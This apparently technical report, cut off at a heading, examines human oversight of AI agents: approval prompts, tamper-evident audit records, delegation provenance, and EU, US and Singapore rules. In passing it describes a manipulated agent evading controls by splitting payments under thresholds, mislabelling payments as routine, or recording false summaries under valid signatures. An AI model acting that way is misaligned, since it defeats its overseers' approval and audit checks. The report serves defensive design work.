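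In Rosomakho and colleagues' transaction challenge, the approver can be an administrator, a manager or the owner of the data, even when the agent is acting for someone else. The authorization server chooses the approver according to its own policy. That server doesn't have to be the one that issued the agent's original token, so a payment service could address the challenge to the employer's server, which has records of who manages whom. The payment service would first have to trust that server to approve payments. A large corporate customer could probably arrange this, but a small one might not be able to.

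In Rosenberg and White's AAuth, the approver can be a "live agent", their term for a human member of staff. For example, an AI customer-service agent may transfer funds only after an employee approves the transfer. Kumaresan's format can require approval from several people. In one example, a marketing chief and a brand manager must both sign before an agent publishes a post. How the approval request reaches them depends on the product, so asking a deputy when the manager hasn't replied for ten minutes would be a product feature, not part of the protocol.

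*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) describes a separate protocol, also called AAuth, that gives each user a "person server" to handle decisions about the user's agents. The server can give the decision-maker the agent's mission, history and justification, and the user can ask the agent questions before consenting. This would help a supervisor who knows nothing about the agent's task. But the protocol allows the decision-maker to be "human or AI", so an overseer who wants a person to decide has to configure that and trust the server to follow it.

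These proposals can therefore send a question to a supervisor, but the employer has no common message for telling other companies' services which decisions need a supervisor.

### How many prompts can a person answer?

South's forecast that users will approve thousands of requests by reflex is a serious objection to all of this. If the sub-agent makes 20 calls a minute and each one needs approval, the user faces 1,200 prompts an hour. If only payments need approval, and one call in a hundred is a payment, that falls to 12. That is still one every five minutes, and few people would read the last as carefully as the first. The agent also does less work while it waits for an answer, which gives the user a reason to click quickly.

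South's forecast is not a measured result, and CHEQ, AAuth, the evidence challenge and counter-sign come with no tests on human approvers. Schrock's test suite checks that the software refuses expired challenges and substituted payments, which is necessary but doesn't test whether a tired manager would notice a wrong payee. Approval rates alone wouldn't settle this either. If people approved nearly every request, they might have stopped reading, or the agent might have been proposing sensible payments. A better experiment would mix wrong payments with right ones and count how many of the wrong ones people rejected at different numbers of prompts per hour.

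Surapani and colleagues' proposal to reserve prompts for consequential actions is still sensible, but its effectiveness depends on who decides which actions are consequential. The payment service can identify a charge as consequential because it costs money and can't easily be reversed, but without the user's spending cap, it may request approval when the user sees no need. The host has the cap, but a manipulated agent application could classify every payment as routine. It is safer to let the service set the minimum approval requirements and let the user add more, which CHEQ's rules allow.

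An attacker can also evade a fixed threshold by splitting a payment into smaller ones. If payments above 100 dollars require confirmation, a hostile page could have the sub-agent send three deposits of 95 dollars without a human confirming any of them. To prevent this, the service would have to add up related payments, which requires the same shared count as a budget.

Several services can also overload a user together, even if each sends only a few prompts. If an airline, a hotel and a payment company each ask for confirmation twice, the user gets six prompts for one trip, and no service has access to the others' prompts. Rosenberg and colleagues expected users to want one confirmation server for many services, mainly to review their decisions in one place. Such a server could also group related prompts or warn that a user is answering too fast to be reading them, but it would learn a lot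 about the user's life.

CIBA partly defends against unwanted prompts by letting the authorization server require a secret user code before it contacts the user's phone. This stops a stranger who knows only the user's email address from triggering prompts. The client has to ask the user for the code each time and MUST NOT store it. This works at a shop counter, where the user is present, but an agent booking a flight overnight would have to contact the user for the code before it could request approval.

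Spending caps and narrow permissions can handle most routine calls without prompting the user. For the Tokyo trip, asking the user once, just before payment, seems about right, because by then they can see the airline, departure time and price.

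## Can a record prove which human decision stood behind an action?

A month after the Tokyo trip, the user finds the 847-dollar charge on a card statement and tells the bank that nobody approved it. The payment service keeps an ordinary log, which contains this entry:

```
2026-12-05T10:03:00Z  create_payment  allowed
user=user-307  agent=booking-agent  token=c41d77
amount=847.00  currency=USD  payee=airline
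```

The bank needs to know whether the entry identifies the right agent and person, whether anyone has altered it, and whether it is tied to this exact payment and the approval behind it. A log can easily have one of these properties without the others.

The entry probably identifies the right parties. The service copied both names from a token that the authorization server had signed and that named the booking agent in an actor claim. This identification fails only if several agents share one set of credentials.

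An administrator at the payment service could still change 847 to 1,847, or delete the entry, and leave no trace in the file.

The entry also has no link to an approval. "Allowed" means the token was valid and included `payments.create`. The user might have approved this fare on a phone a minute earlier, agreed that morning to any flight under 1,500 dollars, or granted the scope in November for a different trip. The log would look the same in all three cases, and sealing it against alteration wouldn't help the bank tell them apart.

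### The audit fields in the AIMS draft

In the AIMS draft, Kasselman and colleagues treat logging as a security control. Deployments MUST keep durable logs of authorization decisions and of any later steps to reduce or revoke access, and the records MUST be tamper-evident. Each audit event must record at least the following:

| Mandatory field | Possible value for the Tokyo payment |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | `spiffe://travel-company/booking-agent` |
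| Delegated subject (user or system), if there is one | `user-307` |
| Resource or tool | Payment service |
| Action requested and authorization decision | `create_payment`, allowed |
| Time and an identifier for the transaction or request | 10:03, `97f2` |
| Security or risk state that influenced the decision | Low risk |
| Remediation or revocation, with its cause | None |

None of these fields identifies a human approval. The delegated subject is the person whose authority the agent used, but that person may not have approved the action. They may have been asleep at the time, or a manager may have given the approval, as with a business trip. The authorization decision is the software's decision to allow the call. Elsewhere the draft requires a user's click to be bound to a grant from the authorization server, but the list doesn't require the log to record which grant. A company could fill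 in every mandatory field for every payment and still be unable to show that a person had approved any of the payments.

The draft also gives no format for the record and no method for making it tamper-evident. One company might log the action as `create_payment` and another might add the amount and payee, and both would comply. Kasselman and colleagues say implementations SHOULD let operators reconstruct the whole chain of a task across services. That helps the companies involved but gives a user or a bank no way to check what those companies report.

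The draft advises services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the full token, so that a thief who steals the log can't use the tokens. But an auditor who has only the hash can't read what the token permitted, so somebody has to keep that information separately.

### One identifier inside one company

The transaction token that passes between a company's own programs can help to connect their logs. Kasselman and colleagues explain that its issuer adds a unique transaction identifier and details such as the caller's network address. If every program at the payment service logs the identifier, an investigator can collect the entries for one payment:

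```
10:03:00.1  gateway      txn=97f2  booking-agent requests 847
10:03:00.3  fraud-check  txn=97f2  low risk
10:03:00.6  card-charge  txn=97f2  847 to airline
```

This is better than logging the access token, because the identifier `97f2` belongs to only one payment, while the agent might use the same token for 50.

The identifier links the company's own steps to each other, though, and an approval appears among them only if the company has recorded one. The identifier may also be lost when a program calls another company. The program can exchange its transaction token for an access token to make the call, but the draft doesn't require the new token to carry the old identifier. The airline's log may therefore have a different identifier for the same purchase.

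The transaction challenge by Rosomakho and colleagues could partly link an action to its approval, because it puts the same `txn` value in the approval request and the resulting token. A payment company that reused this value internally could trace the charge back to the approval. The bank would still have to trust the logs of both the approval and the charge.

### Hash chains and witnesses

A hash, like the digest in Schrock's evidence challenge, is a short code calculated from a text, and nobody can feasibly construct another text with the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the previous entry's code, so changing an old entry changes every later code.

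A toy version needs only arithmetic. Multiply the previous code by 7, add the amount in the new entry, and keep the last three digits. The first entry has a previous code of 0. Suppose the user approves 847 dollars, the payment service mistakenly charges 1,400, and the airline then charges 20 dollars for a seat. Later, an administrator hides the mistake by changing the approval to 1,400:

| Entry | Original amount | Code | Amount after the change | Code |
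|---|---|---|---|---|
| User approves a fare | 847 | 847 | 1,400 | 400 |
| Service charges the card | 1,400 | 329 | 1,400 | 200 |
| Airline charges for a seat | 20 | 323 | 20 | 420 |

The second code, for example, is 7 × 847 + 1,400 = 7,329, which leaves 329. An administrator who changed only the first amount would be caught, because the stored codes would no longer follow from the entries. (With this toy rule it would be easy to find another amount that gave the same code. Real hash functions exist to prevent that.)

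But the payment company can recalculate all three codes and sign the new chain with its own key. The codes 400, 200 and 420 match the altered entries, and the signature is genuine. A bank that receives only this version can't detect the change. A chain that only the operator signs therefore protects the operator against a careless or dishonest employee who lacks the signing key, but it isn't independent evidence against the operator.

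An independent witness can help the bank detect a changed chain. Suppose the payment company sends its third and latest code, 323, to an outside organisation at 10:05, and this witness signs the code and the time together. If the company later produces a chain whose third code is 420, the bank can ask the witness and discover the conflict. The witness doesn't need to see the entries for this to work.

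A company that sends a code once an hour can rewrite anything from the last hour. A witness also can't tell whether an entry was true when the company wrote it. If the company had recorded a false approval of 1,400 dollars from the start, the chain would preserve it. The best protection against that is an approval signed with a key the company doesn't hold, as in Kumaresan's counter-sign.

### An architecture for linked records

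*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual draft from May, is the most complete proposal for joining these pieces. In this design, the user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own behaviour. An auditing service collects and signs the records, and an auditor later compares them with what the user asked for and with the authority in force at the time. The auditor doesn't have to trust the agent, because the outside service makes its own record of each request as it arrives.

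There are four types of record. Interaction records cover prompts, approvals and refusals. Delegation records state who gave authority to whom, and authorization transition records capture each change in that authority. Action records describe what the agent did. In the Tokyo booking they might form this trail:

| Record | Identifier | Parent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | `int-1` | None | User asks for a flight under $1,500 |
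| Delegation | `del-1` | `int-1` | Orchestrator lets the booking agent search |
| Interaction | `int-2` | `del-1` | User approves $847 to the airline |
| Authorization transition | `auth-1` | `int-2` | `payments.create` added after the user's approval |
| Action | `act-1` | `int-2` | Booking agent pays $847 to the airline |

Every record has the same trace identifier, which the agents and services pass along in a token or an HTTP header. The bank could start from the disputed charge and follow the parent links to the approval and then to the original request. The transition records would show whether the agent had the authority to pay at 10:03.

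The draft's sample records show why the order of events matters. In one, an agent uses `calendar.write` to create an event at 10:00. In another, with the same trace identifier, the user's approval adds `calendar.write` at 10:02. This order is surely an accident of the examples, but an auditor would want to catch an action that came before its approval, and a log of successful calls wouldn't reveal it.

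However, a parent identifier such as `int-2` is only a label, so someone who could replace the contents of `int-2` and keep its number could attach the payment to a different approval. The architecture offers two defences against this, attestation and a transparency log. Attestation supplies evidence of which software produced a record and how it was configured. A transparency log adds each signed record, or its hash, to a list that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, and returns a receipt. The IETF published an architecture for such logs, originally intended for supply chains, as RFC 9943 in June, and Birkholz co-wrote it.

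Both defences are optional, and one company may fill several roles. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that an agent's operator who also runs the recorder could collude with it, so they call for either an independent recorder or registration with a transparency log. They also concede that the design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators in every role collude.

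### No working group for audit

The May draft listed 11 pieces of standards work, including formats for the records, a way to pass the audit context between services, a search interface for auditors, and rules for using attestation and transparency logs. The most relevant to an overseer was a format that links the agent's request for approval and the user's response (approval, refusal or timeout) to the resulting authority.

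The proponents wanted a new IETF working group to do this. A message to the OAuth group, signed Mirja and Henk, set out a charter with four deliverables: an architecture, data models for the records, extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and deployment advice. The data models and extensions were to become standards. The group would not have set auditing policies or compliance rules.

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) was the formal request for a session to form the group, with about 100 people expected. Yaroslav Rosomakho was the proposed chair, and Pamela Dingle had joined as a proponent. The request identified only the data model as entirely new, since OAuth, workload identity, attestation and transparency logs already existed. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to Kühlewind's request history, five weeks after Fletcher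 had told the OAuth group that audit was a gap.

In September, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) published a revision of the draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, which is valid until 11 March 2027. The revision adds a case very similar to the Tokyo booking. A user asks for a cheap flight but gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket after the request passes through the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. To claim a refund, the user needs to know which agent went wrong. With linked records, an auditor could find the first agent whose outgoing request no longer matched the incoming one.

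The revision reorganises the standards work into six items and no longer lists the format for escalation messages. Approvals and refusals would still appear in interaction records, but another standard would have to define how the question reaches the user and how the answer gets back. Under the revision, auditing happens after the fact and live enforcement is out of scope. No working group has adopted the draft, and its field names are still placeholders, so companies can't yet exchange these records.

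### Keeping what the user saw

An approval record is of little use in a dispute if it doesn't show what the user approved. In the framework from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, Liu and colleagues put a signed record of what the user saw and confirmed inside the access token, along with an audit trail. The payment service therefore receives proof of consent with the agent's call and doesn't have to request it from another company later.

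A record of both the page shown to the user and the machine-readable policy would settle some disputes that a list of scopes can't. If the page offered "the cheapest flight to Tokyo" but the policy allowed payments to anyone, an auditor could compare the two and find that the user had never agreed to the broader permission.

However, the authorization server signs the evidence, so the user and the bank have to trust that server's record of what the screen displayed. The evidence also describes only the moment of consent. If the user approved a policy for flights up to 1,500 dollars, the token proves that approval for every payment the policy allows. It doesn't prove that the user saw the 847-dollar fare, unless the agent requested separate authorization for it.

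### Both companies sign

The dispute may also be between companies. If the company that runs the booking sub-agent claims it never requested the payment, its log contradicts the payment service's log, and each company can edit its own. Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, calls this "my-log-versus-your-log" and proposes that both companies sign one shared record. For the flight:

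1. The booking company signs a request that states the payment's terms, names the payment service and is valid for a limited time. It can no longer deny having asked.
2. Before paying, the payment service checks the booking company's identity and tests the request against fixed rules, such as a spending limit.
3. The payment service signs the outcome and the result of each rule. The outcome may be that it executed, denied or escalated the request, among other possibilities. The statement contains a hash of the request, which ties the two together.
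4. Each company signs an acknowledgment that it has received the other's statement. This confirms receipt and doesn't mean that the company agrees.

Each signed request can have at most one signed outcome. If the airline received 847 dollars twice, the payment service would need two requests from the booking company to justify the charges. Refusals leave the same kind of record as payments, so the payment service can later prove that its limit worked. The companies SHOULD also register the record with a transparency log so that outsiders can verify when it existed.

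A company might accept a refusal and then withhold its acknowledgment to avoid leaving evidence. Under Mih's proposal, the other company then registers its own half of the record and notes that the deadline passed. If a company can't sign, the payment service is allowed to go ahead but must mark the record as having reduced assurance. Mih expects such one-sided records to remain common for years.

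The exchange binds organisations, and neither signature shows that a human approved the payment. An outcome of "escalated" means that the service referred the request to a person, but it doesn't include that person's answer. Mih allows the request to refer to a separate receipt for the user's authorization, which another draft would define. The formats of the signed statements and the method for linking records when a third company's agent joins are also undecided. The design works well for a dispute between two companies but only partly serves the user.

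### Human Delegation Provenance

Another approach is to record the human's request at the start and pass that record along with the task. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), a paper from the security company Helixar, gives each task a Human Delegation Provenance token. The token identifies the user and states the request in ordinary language, such as "book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday for at most 1,500 dollars". It can also list permitted tools and set a maximum number of delegation steps, or hops. The issuer signs this part of the token, and the signature is called the root.

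Each agent then adds an entry with its name, the time and a summary of what it intends to do. Every new signature covers everything before it:

```
signature 1 = sign(root, hop 1)
signature 2 = sign(root, signed hop 1, hop 2)
signature 3 = sign(root, signed hop 1, signed hop 2, hop 3)
```

The payment service can verify the token with the issuer's public key, the current session identifier and the time, without contacting another server. For a risky action, the user can issue a second token that refers to the first, so the approval of the 847-dollar fare could have its own signed record.

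Dalugoda reports that checking a ten-hop chain takes less than two milliseconds and that such a token is about four to eight kilobytes. These figures are the only evaluation. They suggest the method is fast enough, but Dalugoda didn't test whether investigators could use the tokens to find out what went wrong in a real task.

The first version has a serious limitation, which Dalugoda acknowledges. It signs every hop with the issuer's key, so a signature shows that the issuer recorded the hop, but not that the named agent took part. Agents must either ask the issuer to sign or hold the issuer's key themselves, in which case a compromised agent could forge the whole chain. The next version is planned to give each agent its own key.

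The last hop can also be removed from the chain without detection. Dalugoda argues that removing a hop makes the later signatures fail, but the last hop has no later signatures. Somebody could delete hop 3 and its signature, and the remaining token would pass every check. A witness that had received the full chain would reveal the deletion, but the design deliberately avoids depending on outside parties.

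Even a chain that no one has forged can mislead, because a manipulated agent could record a deposit to a stranger as an airline fee under a valid signature. Dalugoda leaves detecting such false summaries to other software. Dalugoda also cites the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which found that only one of 30 deployed agent systems cryptographically signed its requests.

Set against the three properties the bank needs, the proposals have these strengths and gaps:

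| Text | Identifies agent and person | Reveals alteration | Tied to a human approval | Verdict on audit binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS draft | Required | Required, with no method | Not required | Advised in part |
| Audit architecture | Yes | If a transparency log is used | Through linked records | Advised |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Signed by the authorization server | To the consent, which may cover many payments | Left to a companion draft |
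| Bilateral attestation | Companies and their agents | Yes, with both signatures | Only through an optional receipt | Advised in part |
| Human Delegation Provenance | User yes, agents only by the issuer's word | Yes, except for the last hop | To the user's request, or to a second token | Specified in part |

### Linked records and the user's privacy

The identifier that lets a bank trace the Tokyo payment also lets other companies trace the user. If the flight search, the payment and the hotel booking share it, any two of those services can compare their records and reconstruct the trip. Over a year, an agent that handles someone's shopping, travel and medical appointments would leave a linked record of much of that person's life. Each request also carries the list of earlier agents, so a service can see who else is involved without comparing records. Kuehlewind and Birkholz point out that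 companies already use similar tracing data to profile accounts, and that attackers use it for reconnaissance.

The first proposal is to register a hash of each conversation and keep the text elsewhere under tighter control. A plain hash gives little protection for short records. Someone who knows the rest of the entry, and that the fare was a whole number of dollars up to 1,500, can hash all 1,500 possibilities and see which matches. Mih recommends registering commitments, which typically mix a secret random value into the hash so that guessing doesn't work. Even then, the registration reveals that something happened at 10:03.

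Another answer is to limit who can link the records. The agent could use a different identifier with each service, or encrypt the shared identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. When a task leaves a company, the software could also replace the list of earlier agents with a meaningless code, and only the company where the task began would keep the key. This keeps the airline and the payment service from linking the user's records. But the bank would then need the travel company's help to trace the charge, and the travel company may be at fault.

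The conflict between hiding a user's identity and proving their authorization is sharper in Human Delegation Provenance. An agent can remove the user's identity before passing a token on, but this invalidates the root signature. Dalugoda therefore requires the stripped token to be marked as audit-only, and nobody can use it to verify the user's authorization.

Businesses have privacy interests too. Mih would let a company disclose selected fields to an auditor and hide the rest, but acknowledges that someone might still reconstruct the company's client list by correlating its registered records. The draft does not fully solve this problem.

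Append-only logs also make deletion difficult. If the log holds only hashes, a company can delete the approval and leave a hash that reveals almost nothing. Without the approval, though, the hash can't prove anything about the payment, so the company has to keep the approval for at least as long as the user can dispute the charge.

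## Do laws or official frameworks require these controls?

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring these controls. It requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems, stop them and trace what they did, but these duties don't apply yet and will cover only some agents. Official frameworks in the United States and Singapore address agents more directly but aren't binding.

### What Article 14 lets a person do

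The Act mostly regulates "high-risk" systems, and the uses it lists include recruitment but not booking flights. Suppose an employer uses an agent to rank job applicants. The agent sends some names to another company's background-check agent and sends rejections through an outside email service. The company that sells the recruitment agent is the provider, and the employer is the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the rule on human oversight. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

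- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

These powers belong to the employer's overseers, such as recruiters, not to the applicants. The definition of a deployer also excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A traveller using an AI agent to book a holiday would therefore have no deployer duties, whatever the system's risk class.

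Article 14 requires a way to stop the system, but not a way to resume it, so it requires less than a pause. But the system must be able to stop in a "safe state", which goes further than OAuth revocation, because revocation removes access regardless of where the agent is in its task. If a recruiter revokes the email token after the agent has sent 30 of 80 rejections, the agent stops, but 50 applicants are left waiting and the employer may not know which ones.

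One way to intervene would be to remove a single permission, so that the agent can rank applicants but not email them. However, the text joins "intervene" and "interrupt" with "or", so a provider could reasonably argue that a stop button is enough.

Article 14 requires human approval before an action only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. This rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. In hiring, the recruiter must be able to override an agent's rejection of an applicant, but the agent may already have sent it.

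### What Article 12 requires in the log

High-risk systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The Act therefore requires both a human decision and a record of who made it for these systems. The recruitment agent's log doesn't have to identify the recruiter, and the article doesn't require any log to be tamper-evident.

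A 2026 paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together. It contends that many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation or oversight, which such logs miss. This interpretation goes beyond what the text of Article 12 clearly requires. But it is hard to see how an employer could monitor its recruitment agent properly without recording when recruiters overrode it.

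Compared with the five controls, the two articles require the following:

| Control | What the AI Act requires of a high-risk system | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A person can stop it in a safe state | Resuming with the same authority |
| Scoped demotion | A person can intervene or interrupt | Removing one permission |
| Delegation limit | Nothing specific | Breadth, depth, recipients and totals |
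| Human escalation | Two people confirm a remote biometric match | Approval before other actions |
| Audit binding | Automatic logs | A verifiable link to a human decision, or even a name outside biometrics |

### Why many agents are not high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* page describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Or it can have a use listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list of uses is exhaustive, so an agent that books flights, orders groceries or sorts a private mailbox normally falls outside it.

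Even a listed use can be exempt if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a later assessment. The provider must document this judgement and register the system. A system that profiles people can't be exempt, and a recruitment agent very likely does profile them.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify more agents as high-risk than the list suggests. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose. An office assistant that could feasibly screen job applications might therefore be high-risk even if its maker never mentions recruitment. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption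 against broadly marketed systems and warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service may not be enough to rebut it.

Under the draft, a provider can't avoid the high-risk class just by adding a human approval step, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. Splitting the work among several agents wouldn't avoid it either, because the European Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

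The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission didn't publish the draft until 19 May. EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, reported that the final version was scheduled for the end of the year.

### The dates now in force

Articles 12 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. The regulation cites late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons.

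Some systems will have even longer to comply. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This rule is harder to apply to an agent whose provider replaces the language model every few months than to a machine that stays the same for ten years, because each replacement might count as a significant change.

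### Do the European standards cover agent permissions?

Neither article mentions tokens, scopes or grants. That detail could come from harmonised standards, which translate legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies don't have to use these standards, but a provider that follows one listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the law. If a standard on human oversight included a message for suspending an agent's grant, providers would have a strong reason to support that message.

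No finished standard specifies whether a stop must reach an agent's tokens or whether a log must identify the grant behind an action. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, lists a standard on quality management as published, but those on logging (prEN 18229-1) and human oversight (prEN 18229-3) as still in development. The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international counterpart to the logging draft had reached its final draft by June. A provider designing a recruitment agent today therefore has no settled European answer to either question.

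The European standards bodies have tried to speed up this work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets them skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well. They would then address the comments only in the next version, so if an engineer pointed out that the logging draft ignored delegation, the fix might have to wait until then. Outsiders also have trouble following the process, and on 27 November the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how these standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

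### NIST and Singapore

The United States has no federal law on the identity of AI agents, according to Otsuka and colleagues. In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the federal standards agency, published a concept paper on software and AI agent identity and authorization. In it, NIST asks industry how organisations should identify agents, limit their access, handle authority delegated by a user, and link an agent's actions to a human's authorization. These questions bear on delegation limits and audit binding. But Otsuka and colleagues report that the paper has five focus areas and no implementation guidance, so it contains no requirements for companies to follow. They also report that NIST's AI centre, CAISI, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative the same month.

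Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. According to Otsuka and colleagues, it has four dimensions. The first is to assess and limit risks in advance, including by restricting which tools and data an agent can use. The second is to keep humans meaningfully accountable, with checkpoints where a person must approve significant actions. The other two cover technical controls and the responsibilities of end users.

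This is closer to human escalation than anything in Article 14 except its biometrics provision, and it isn't limited to a list of high-risk uses. A company that followed it would probably have the user approve the $847 Tokyo fare before payment. The verdict for human escalation is "advised" because the framework sets no message format. Its limits on tools and data don't count as scoped demotion because a company can set them all before the task starts.

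### Requiring an outcome or requiring a protocol feature

Article 14 requires that a person be able to stop the system, but not that the protocol include a specific feature for this, such as a defined "suspend this grant" message that every service must recognise. Inside one company this hardly matters, because the company can reach every component and choose its own method.

It matters a great deal for the recruitment agent, because two of the services involved belong to other companies. After the recruiter presses "stop", the background-check agent may still be working through a list of names. The employer and its provider would have to build or negotiate:

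1. a register of every grant and token that the agent and its sub-agents hold elsewhere
2. a way to have each authorization server suspend them
3. a procedure for stopping the background-check company's own agent
4. confirmation from each company that the stop worked
5. a shared identifier that connects the companies' logs

The Act leaves part of this to contracts. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The provider can cite this to demand a stop procedure, but it and each supplier must still design one. If 40 providers each used the same 25 outside services, they could need up to 1,000 separate procedures. With a common format, each of the 65 companies would implement it once, although they would still have to agree on who may send a stop.

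*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, describes the same problem using three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can act alone. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. With each tier, the deploying organisation can apply fewer of the controls itself. A law that makes a single company responsible for stopping an agent works well only in the first tier.

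There are good reasons for a law to specify only outcomes. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, before MCP existed, and MCP has since changed how clients register and removed sessions. A message format written into the Act would probably be obsolete by now, and changing it would take another regulation. Article 14 also covers systems as different as medical devices and recruitment software, which need to be stopped in different ways. A provider could also implement a prescribed message correctly and still leave a recruiter unable to tell when to use it.

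The opposing view is that companies can't meet the duty across organisational boundaries without common formats. The outside email service isn't a high-risk AI system, so Article 14 doesn't oblige it to accept a stop from the recruiter. The article also requires providers to build in oversight measures only "when technically feasible". A provider could argue that a stop reaching into other companies isn't feasible without a standard message, which would leave the deployer to find its own solution.

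The employer has limited ways to stop outside agents. It could route all its agent's calls through its own gateway and block them there, or use only suppliers that agree to a stop procedure. But the gateway wouldn't stop a background-check agent that already has the names and its own credentials. A large employer could demand more from its suppliers, while a small one might have to give up outside agents.

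There is a better case for setting the outcome in law and the format in a standard, which is how the European system is meant to work. To help the recruiter, the standard would have to define the stop broadly enough. Surapani and colleagues argue that a person should be able to delegate a bounded task, see what the agent did with that authority, intervene while the work is running and contest the result afterwards. Their test applies wherever an agent uses the delegated authority. If a standard required only the recruitment software itself to stop, a product could pass while its background-check agent was still running.

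## Why do the building blocks of the standards shape which oversight is feasible?

Most of the specifications that a payment service could adopt use OAuth's building blocks: a consent page, a grant, a token with scopes, and a server that checks the token. These suit some kinds of oversight much better than others. An argument for why has six premises:

1. Consent is a single event.
2. A token carries access, not a task.
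3. Scopes follow the service's functions.
4. A service may check a token without contacting its issuer.
5. The client starts most exchanges.
6. Each server receives a call, not the workflow.

If all six premises hold, the user decides at the start, and later calls rely on a stored copy of that decision. Limits that the authorization server can set when it issues a token, such as the audience and expiry time, are then easy to implement. Pausing, demotion, approval of a particular payment and a shared budget are hard because they depend on later events. However, some of the premises describe habits that implementers could change while still using OAuth.

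### Consent is a single event

Asking for consent only once, at the start, makes human escalation hard, because the user agrees to some flight under 1,500 dollars before the sub-agent has found one. Asking once is customary with OAuth, but OAuth doesn't limit a client to one authorization. The transaction challenge by Rosomakho and colleagues, for example, obtains fresh consent for a single payment with ordinary OAuth tokens. Designers ask only once mainly because prompts annoy people, as they would under any other protocol.

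### A token carries access, not a task

This makes audit binding hard. McGuinness argues in *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile* that even Rich Authorization Requests specify what an agent may do but not the task it is doing it for. A token could name the airline and the $1,500 cap and still work after the user has cancelled the trip.

A token could carry either an identifier for the approved request or the meaning of the task itself. The identifier would take one extra claim, and the authorization server already has the information because the user consents before the server issues the token, so leaving it out is only a custom. Carrying the task's meaning is much harder. Whatever the token format, the payment service can't judge whether 847 dollars is "the cheapest flight to Tokyo" without the search results.

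### Scopes follow the service's functions

This makes scoped demotion hard, because the user wants to prevent an effect and a scope covers an operation. Zhou and Zhang give an example in which a user lets an agent send a particular summary to Alice. The written policy records the content and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service validates it correctly and would deliver the summary to Bob as well. They state the condition that this breaks:

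α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects those credentials and rules allow, α translates those effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The condition means the system must not allow anything the user didn't permit. In the example, ⟦P⟧ contains one delivery to Alice, but the credential allows any message to anyone.

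In a demotion, the user withdraws a power, so ⟦P⟧ shrinks, and the same condition fails until the credentials or the checks on them also permit less.

The building blocks of the standards unavoidably limit oversight in part, because a service can enforce only restrictions it can check. An airline can refuse payments above 900 dollars, but it has no way to tell which purchases a manager would dislike. Most scopes are coarse only by convention, since a service can define finer permissions for its own functions.

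### A service may check a token without contacting its issuer

Relying on the token alone can delay a pause or a demotion until the token expires. This reliance is optional, since OAuth also offers introspection.

The service usually decides whether to check that a token is still valid, and the overseer has no say in it. Kumar requires a resource server to check revocation or token status only "when the deployment's risk model requires online state". A payment company that considers its risks low could follow this rule and still accept a token that the user has paused.

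### The client starts most exchanges

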